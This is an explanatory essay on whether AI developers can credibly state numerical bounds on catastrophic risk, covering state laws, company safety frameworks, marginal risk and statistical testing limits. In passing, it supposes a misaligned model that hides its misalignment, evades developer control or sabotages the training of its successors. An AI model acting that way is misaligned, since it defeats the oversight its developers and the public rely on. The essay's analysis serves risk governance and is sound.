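# Can AI developers credibly state numerical bounds on catastrophic risk?

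## What a numerical bound on catastrophic risk says

A numerical bound on catastrophic risk is a claim that the probability of some very large harm is no higher than a stated figure. Safety regulators have used such figures for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Some researchers and campaigners now want developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to state similar figures and keep to them, though others doubt that anyone has the evidence to do so.

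Suppose a developer writes, "The probability that this model contributes to a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, with 95% confidence." Two companies could publish this same sentence and mean very different things, because almost every phrase in it can be defined in more than one way.

### Which harm counts

Catastrophic risk is, loosely, the chance of very large harm, though definitions differ on how large. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish how they manage such risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

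The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The definition includes no probability. Its closest term is "material", which the legislature did not quantify.

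New York adopted this cut-off fairly recently. The state's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers then replaced that term with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reads the amended law and SB 53 as now sharing a definition.

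Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing these risks, the term refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

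These definitions differ greatly. If a model gave a small group expert help in making a nerve agent, and the group injured sixty people with it in a railway station, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of Anthropic's definition. A figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a much bolder claim about catastrophes as SB 53 defines them than about the collapse of global systems, because they could come about in many more ways.

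A bound on the smaller harm would mostly cover the larger one too, since anything that kills millions also kills more than 50 people. But California's SB 53 counts only single incidents of the listed kinds. A society could also collapse through a long series of incidents that each fall below the law's threshold, and a bound written in SB 53's terms would not cover that risk.

A cut-off for catastrophe also discards information about the size of harms. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, instead defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. By that measure, losing one life for certain is equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 lives, since each amounts to one expected death. A bound on catastrophe counts only the second. Regulators outside AI often avoid relying on a single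 cut-off. Koessler and colleagues find that limits on fatalities usually set a separate likelihood for each of several levels of severity.

### Which model, and over what period

"This model" could mean the version the public uses, the same model without its safeguards, or a stronger one available only to the developer's staff. SB 53 covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model can be covered before any customer uses it. *CENTRY* points out more generally that risk can change with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of deployment, so it is not a fixed property of a model in isolation. A bound therefore needs to come with a description of the circumstances it applies to, and it stops applying when they change.

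AI models change quickly. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report on the catastrophic risk from its models every three to six months. An annual probability of catastrophe therefore covers a period in which the company would publish two to four reports and may well replace the model in question.

The period also affects the arithmetic. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. If ten companies each ran that risk independently for ten years, the total would be about 1 in 100, even though each company had stayed within its bound. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each hour of flight, so it can't be compared directly with an annual figure. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year would run a risk of about 1 in 114,000 from a type of failure whose probability was right at the limit.

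Delayed harm poses a further difficulty. Among the dangers Anthropic lists is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Such a model, working inside an AI company, could interfere with the training of its successors and so raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe". A developer who offers an annual figure has to decide whether to count this risk in the year of the sabotage or the year of the catastrophe.

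### Absolute and marginal risk

"Contributes to" is also ambiguous between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model, which developers usually assess after accounting for their safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds, given that other models already exist.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack this year is 1 in 1,000 without the new model and 1.05 in 1,000 with it. The marginal risk is then 1 in 20,000, well within the developer's stated bound. Suppose also that a third of the potential attackers would choose the new model, and that most of them would otherwise have used a rival's. The chance that an attacker succeeds with the new model's help is then about 1 in 3,000, which exceeds the bound.

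The argument for counting only the marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if people can easily get an equivalent elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models whose parameters anyone can download, arguing that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Anthropic has moved partway in the same direction. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

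Marginal risk is measured against a chosen baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that this choice is inconsistent across assessments. It also warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which absolute risk climbs unnoticed through a series of small steps. If ten developers have similar models, each can compare itself with a world that contains the other nine and correctly report that it adds almost no risk, however dangerous the ten are together.

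California's SB 53 partly closes off this route. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A developer can therefore use a textbook as the baseline, but not a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. It also requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any risk report in which marginal reasoning plays a major role.

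### Bounds and thresholds

A bound is a claim about how large a risk is, while a threshold is a limit that someone sets in advance, with consequences for crossing it. A developer connects the two when it offers a bound as proof that it has stayed below a threshold.

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size over a given time, as the aviation and nuclear figures do. Capability thresholds instead limit what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk. Anthropic, for example, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The terms are easy to mix up, and Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI at one time called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

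Capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers use them because capabilities can be tested. A developer can check, for example, whether a model gives good instructions for growing a pathogen. To turn the result into a probability of mass death, it would also have to know how many people want to cause mass death this way, how competent they are, whether the safeguards would stop them and how well society would respond. A model that crosses a capability threshold might still pose little risk because hardly anyone would misuse it, and a model that stays below every threshold might cause a disaster by a route that nobody had thought to test. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore useful evidence for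 a numerical bound on risk, but it is not itself a bound.

### Two readings of probability

So far "probability" has passed without comment. There are two common ways to understand it, and they call for different evidence.

A probability can mean a long-run frequency, which is the share of cases in which an event happens over a long series of similar trials. Aviation comes close to this, because aircraft of the same type fly millions of hours and engineers count the parts that fail. A probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly someone with particular evidence should expect an event. This second meaning works for events that can occur only once. A person who puts a disaster at 1 in 10,000 would consider one dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays $10,000 if it happens.

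No AI model has ever destabilized global systems, so nobody can estimate how often this happens by counting past cases. A few years of powerful AI without such an event is some evidence, but it rules out only quite high frequencies. It is also unclear what would count as a similar trial, because each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not. The Frontier Model Forum argues that risk thresholds are harder to set for AI than for aviation for much the same reasons: there is little historical data, failures may take unprecedented forms, and interactions between the technology and society are hard to model.

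Frequencies can still inform parts of the estimate. Terrorist attacks and costly cyberattacks have a history, and a harm at California's threshold gives an analyst more precedents than a harm at Anthropic's does. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, models and expert judgment among the possible sources of a likelihood. When the event has never occurred, though, someone must judge how far the old record applies and fill the gaps in it, so the estimate always depends partly on a degree of belief. Evidence can make one degree of belief far more reasonable than another, so the figure isn't arbitrary, but a reader can't check it by counting past events.

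Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a fair objection to treating the probability of catastrophe as fixed, but a much weaker objection to a bound that specifies the model, the safeguards and the period. Insurers price the risk of a car crash even though it also depends on the driver.

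### An upper bound, and confidence in it

A best estimate is the figure that someone considers most reasonable, while an upper bound is a claim that the probability is no higher than a stated figure. An analyst whose best estimate is 1 in 50,000, but who could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, cannot justify an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, because the probability could be as high as 1 in 500.

Confidence is how sure we can justifiably be, given the evidence, that the bound holds. In the statistics of repeated trials, "95% confidence" means that the method used to produce the bound would, if used repeatedly, give correct bounds at least 95% of the time. An unprecedented catastrophe offers no series of trials, so the 95% has to be a degree of belief too. This seems to make the claim a belief about a belief. It makes most sense if the chance of disaster depends on an unsettled fact, such as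 whether the model is misaligned and hiding it.

Consider an analyst who is 95% sure that a model is sound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year. The analyst gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that the model is misaligned, in which case the chance is 1 in 100. The developer's sentence is now true as written: with 95% confidence, the probability is below 1 in 10,000. But the overall probability that the analyst should assign to a catastrophe is

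0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is five times the advertised bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% of doubt. To bring the overall figure below 1 in 10,000, the analyst would have to reduce that doubt to less than 1%. Making the sound model sounder would barely help.

The confidence attached to a bound matters as much as the bound itself. A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and people can rarely justify being 99% sure of a new argument about a new technology. If a developer publishes the bound without the confidence, or doesn't explain what the confidence refers to, readers can't tell how far to trust the bound.

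### What would make a figure credible

From here on, a stated bound counts as credible if an informed outsider with no stake in the developer's success would accept it on the evidence shown.

Stating a bound credibly takes more than honesty. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company could therefore publish a figure sincerely and legally without persuading anyone who did not already trust it. Credibility also differs from truth, since a model may be as safe as its developer claims even if the published argument fails to establish it. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, found this kind of failure when it judged that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support a rating of "very low" risk.

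Disinterest also needs a definition. Anthropic requires that external reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and that the individuals involved have no close personal ties to its staff. It also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR, which has worked with several of the largest developers, promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

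Developers keep some of their evidence confidential, occasionally for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon is itself dangerous. A reviewer with privileged access may therefore be able to accept a conclusion that the public cannot check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, drew on extensive non-public data in agreeing that catastrophic risk was low. For everyone else, such a conclusion is only as credible as the reviewer. "Low" is also not a numerical bound, and an outsider who readily accepts it may still doubt a figure such as 1 in 10,000.

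## Numerical limits that have been proposed, and what companies and laws require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues noted that year that companies could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by a model's capabilities or in several other ways. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a limit on probability, as regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants do, but it didn't have to. Researchers have proposed ways to set a numerical limit for AI but have said much less about what the number should be.

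### Proposals for a limit

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold in which a system must not raise the chance that cybercriminals do X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points, but they don't specify X or Y. They come closest to giving a figure when they say that a company releasing a system could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help, which is 1 in 10,000 if they mean percentage points. They use this figure to show that every release accepts some risk, and don't recommend it as a limit.

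In 2024 Koessler and colleagues described how a company should use a risk limit once it has one. The company models the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, works out which capabilities would push the risk past the limit, and sets its capability thresholds there. It then bases most decisions on those thresholds, because testers can check them more reliably. The company can also estimate the risk of a particular release and compare it with the limit, but it would not decide on that comparison alone. If the estimate were too high, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Koessler and colleagues thought at the time that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to play a larger part in decisions.

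In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from the research organization SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start with a risk tolerance, the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept. They would eventually like to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Until analysts can quantify severity well, they would attach a probability to a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This figure too is only an illustration, and it is surprisingly permissive. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, such an attack would be more likely than not within seven years, though much damage to infrastructure would fall well short of a catastrophe.

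Developers would then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable targets, each joining a level of capability to the standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches that level. Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted biological attack, and that a model with a certain score on a biology test would create a 1 in 500 chance without safeguards. The safeguards would then have to stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A stronger model that created a 1 in 100 chance would need safeguards that stop 99%. If the developer can't meet that standard, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it can.

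The arithmetic is easy once someone has estimated the 1 in 500. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such figures from structured surveys of experts. A survey might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. The developer can measure whether it has met its targets, but the link between the targets and the risk remains an expert judgment. If the 1 in 500 should have been 1 in 50, safeguards that met the 95% target would leave a risk ten times the tolerance.

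Limits in other industries vary too widely to offer an obvious figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' maximum acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The most lenient limit came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Shipping regulators have tried to derive a limit by weighing deaths against benefits, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues think setting limits for AI may require a similar exercise, but they point out that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances.

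A limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US space launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would likewise have to add them up to state a bound on catastrophe in general.

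### What companies have published

Companies' own policies contain almost no numerical limits on catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, with 0% for a practice the company doesn't mention and 100% for one that meets the highest standard. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

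The companies did better at describing the harm than at stating what probability of it they would accept. Meta scored 75% for its description of the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI specifies a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, but it sets no tolerance for loss of control. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues saw no connection between it and any model of how harm would occur. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, and none documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

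SaferAI carried out this evaluation too, and took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score mostly shows how far a company is from SaferAI's own proposal. The evaluators call the criteria aspirational. They also judged only the published frameworks, and a company may well estimate probabilities in private. But the absence of a probability limit doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

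Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The current version recommends that any frontier developer whose models pass certain capability thresholds make a "strong argument" that the models are safe. It describes what the argument must show in terms of probability but gives no numbers. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If a model could sabotage the organizations that rely on it, the developer should show that it won't do so in a way that leads to "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe.

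Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the policy. For example, one sign that AI has automated AI research would be a doubling in the speed of progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. But that figure measures what models can do, and applying it doesn't require knowing the chance of a disaster.

Anthropic says it prefers arguments because AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be enough. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like, and it would ideally have third parties decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision about its own risk reports. Anthropic's commitment to the strong-argument standard depends on what its competitors do. It promises to meet the standard, and to delay development if necessary, when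 it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticizes this approach. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its co-founder Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a probability of catastrophe. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and the institute advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It also urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. A company could make its thresholds measurable without estimating the chance of catastrophe, for example by publishing the test score at which it will restrict a model.

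OpenAI also relies on capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even during development. The framework does not give a probability below which a risk counts as sufficiently minimized. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

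OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, comes closer to a numerical limit. The company reports estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It also adopts a much lower cut-off for harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it gives no maximum probability when it explains how it decides whether to accept a risk. It sorts models into tiers by capability and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached the next tier. OpenAI (2026) describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

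A developer can use a capability threshold without estimating risk. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could treat doubt about the model's abilities as a reason for caution without knowing how likely a disastrous cyberattack was. But without a risk estimate, the public learned only that the model might be very good at hacking, not how much danger this put them in.

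Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, are vaguer about risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the company only 10% on describing its risk tolerance in words, because it links these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Google DeepMind calls its misalignment levels exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models.

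### What the laws ask for

Koessler and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires measures against systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, to be proportionate to those risks and take account of their "severity and probability". They suggest that developers could use risk thresholds to comply, but the provision contains no figure. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

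California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The definition of catastrophic risk that California shares with New York's RAISE Act doesn't include a probability.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the European code, so the document shows how one well-advised company interprets them. OpenAI evidently believes that it can comply by using internal estimates and capability tiers, without publishing a maximum probability of catastrophe, though a regulator or a court could disagree.

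California's penalty may even discourage companies from publishing numbers. A promise to keep the annual risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 would give the state a definite standard to test, whereas the state would first have to establish what a promise to keep risk "acceptable" meant. Companies write their own rules and can be fined for breaking them, so they have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

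### The case for requiring a number

Koessler and colleagues argue that numerical limits help companies compare risks. A company might set its capability threshold for hacking at a point where the risk is 1 in 1,000 and its threshold for biology where the risk is 1 in 100,000, and never notice the difference. If it estimated both risks in the same units, it could see that it was spending too little effort on hacking. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates alone would reveal the imbalance, even if no one set a limit.

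Their better argument for a limit is that setting one before seeing the risk estimate makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to do so. A published limit also lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes it.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as is common in other high-risk industries. Until then, they want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any major departure from the norms of other industries. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A company that releases a model without stating a limit has still decided how much risk other people should run, and those people can't see what it decided.

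Collman, Rogero and Brewer take this last point furthest in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay, written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, gives their personal views. They believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about frameworks doesn't depend on that belief. They argue that a company that follows its framework and goes ahead is acting as if the dangers outside the framework were small enough to ignore. To know this, the company would need to estimate the chances that it failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, that its tests missed one, and that its safeguards would not work. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, which date from 2023 to 2025, provided for estimating any of these chances. They compare this to walking through a minefield without allowing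 for the mines that a detector can't find.

Collman and colleagues' most telling example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, in which the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Yet Anthropic promised in the same policy to make a compelling case that none of the threats it had not evaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues object that ignorance about a danger is not evidence that it is small. They would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk was below a stated percentage.

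Companies have since addressed part of this criticism. The essay objects that frameworks treat test results as the most a model can do, even though users may later find ways to make it do more. OpenAI now describes a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Anthropic now requires each of its risk reports to include an overall assessment of risk. But neither policy requires a numerical estimate of what the company may have missed.

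A company's conduct is also weaker evidence of its confidence than the essay's title suggests. A company might privately think the remaining danger is large and go ahead anyway, because it expects great benefits or thinks a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic's policy allows for this reasoning. Such a company wouldn't be overconfident, but the public would have even more reason to want its estimate of the risk.

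### Objections and replies

Opponents of requiring numerical estimates worry that companies would manipulate them. If a model can be released only when its estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000, the people producing the estimate will feel pressure to reach that number, and they can adjust many uncertain assumptions to do so. The result might look more scientific than an openly subjective judgment. Koessler and colleagues share this concern and propose that regulators either check the estimates or require outside assessors who each judge one step without estimating the total risk. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. This would make it harder for any one person to steer the result, although whoever chose the steps would still have considerable influence.

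Companies can also game capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The thresholds did not bind the company, but because they were specific, outsiders could see that the model had exceeded them and that xAI had then dropped them.

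Another objection is that people will use general-purpose AI, like electricity, in so many ways that its developer cannot foresee all the consequences or reasonably be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the premise but reply that a regulator can apply a limit only to certain consequences, as courts do when they decide who is liable for an injury. They think a limit is most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company that built on the model could be held responsible.

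Some critics doubt that a society could ever agree on an acceptable chance of mass death. It would have to decide, among other things, how to value future generations and how cautious to be when it knows little. Others reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, and that the difficulty is a reason to start public debate early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) also says that the final decision about acceptable risk requires public discussion and can't rest with developers alone, even though the forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

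The forum is more worried about fixed standards in a competitive market. A developer that kept to a limit from 2023 while its rivals did not could fall behind them without making the world safer. If each developer instead measures only the risk it adds, the total may gradually rise. A limit that applied to every developer would avoid both problems, so there is a reason for regulators to set it. A limit set by one country would do less about developers elsewhere. For this reason Anthropic, which favors national regulation of safety arguments, wants governments to harmonize their standards of evidence.

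The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet produce reliable estimates. Koessler and colleagues, who favor risk thresholds, call this the key argument against them. They point out that there are few past incidents, and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nuclear engineers can often start from component failure rates, while numerical estimates for AI tend to come from experts. Aviation safety methods also deal mainly with accidents, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from people who intend harm and can change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

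For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise between limits on risk, which are hard to apply, and limits on training compute, which track danger less closely. The forum's staff and member companies have an interest in this conclusion, since a risk limit would bind the members, but researchers who want such limits describe the difficulty of applying them in much the same way. The forum is also open to risk thresholds if estimation methods improve.

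Collman and colleagues answer that a developer should put a number on its uncertainty even if the number is a guess. If the developer understands the danger poorly, an honest estimate will have a wide range, and the width is itself important information. They expect people to dispute the figures and welcome such disputes, because developers currently offer nothing definite to dispute. Capability thresholds also require estimates, since a company that decides how much help with biology a model may give novices needs some idea of how many attacks would follow. Leaving out the probability makes that judgment harder to criticize without making it more accurate.

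This is a good reply to someone who thinks developers should publish no figures at all, but it is a weaker argument for a binding limit. Suppose a developer's honest range for the annual chance of catastrophe runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The public would learn a lot from this, above all that the developer can't exclude a chance of 1 in 100. But a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would struggle to apply it, because the limit lies inside the range. Requiring the whole range to fall below the limit would block the model, perhaps needlessly. Accepting a best estimate instead would give the developer a reason to understate the risk. Campos and colleagues would require the developer to wait until its safeguards could keep the risk within the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues would treat the estimate as one consideration among several until the methods improved.

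## What testing can show about rare failures

The most direct way to narrow a developer's range of estimates is to run the model many times and count its failures. This works well when failures are common, but the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very surprising. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

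(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a bound of 3 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, supporting the 1 in 10,000 bound takes about 47,000 trials. Supporting it with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 trials with no failures.

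For an annual risk, each trial is a year of running the system. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year by testing alone, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. Running many copies of the model doesn't reduce the number of years needed, because the bound covers everything that all the copies do in a year, so a year of worldwide use is one trial. If a million copies run for a year without a catastrophe, the bound for each copy is 3 in a million, but the expected number of catastrophes across all of them could still be as high as three a year. One year without a catastrophe supports an upper bound of only 95% on the annual risk, and ten such years support a bound of about 26%.

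### What engineers learned from flight software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to show by testing that flight software was reliable enough. They considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but engineers can seldom afford to test more than ten, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate. Even for a laxer limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

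Some software can be tested faster than it is used. If a program receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, each second of testing covers ten days of use, and Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could expect to reach the first failure in 1.3 years. Flight software receives ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time. A chatbot is closer to the first example, since a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. But a person or another program also has to decide whether each response was a failure, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

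They also examined whether debugging could shorten the wait. In this approach, engineers fix each fault as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the predicted rate met the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining ones are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. An AI developer who patches jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) as users discover them should expect similar diminishing returns.

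Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing. They showed that the chance of its running for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again, and a 1 in 11 chance of doing so for ten times that long. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for about 10,000 years before estimating next year's chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. The rule of three requires 30,000 years, because a 95% bound needs more evidence than a best estimate, but both periods are impractical.

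Nobody really starts with no opinion, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that other evidence can justify a more hopeful starting point. But the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that starting point. In one of their examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing must more or less have believed this before the test began. Such a belief could come from the record of the methods used to build the system. If those methods have produced n safe systems out of n, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has built eight models, all safe, this is 90%. A clean test record would help, but not by several orders of magnitude.

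Regulators reached much the same view. Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour excluded software faults, and that the certification guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors because nobody could verify one. British nuclear guidelines let engineers assume a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because its regulators set a very small limit but did not ask anyone to show that complex software met it.

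In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Tests can quite easily support a claim that the probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 per use, but smaller probabilities are harder to support.

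### Harms common enough to count

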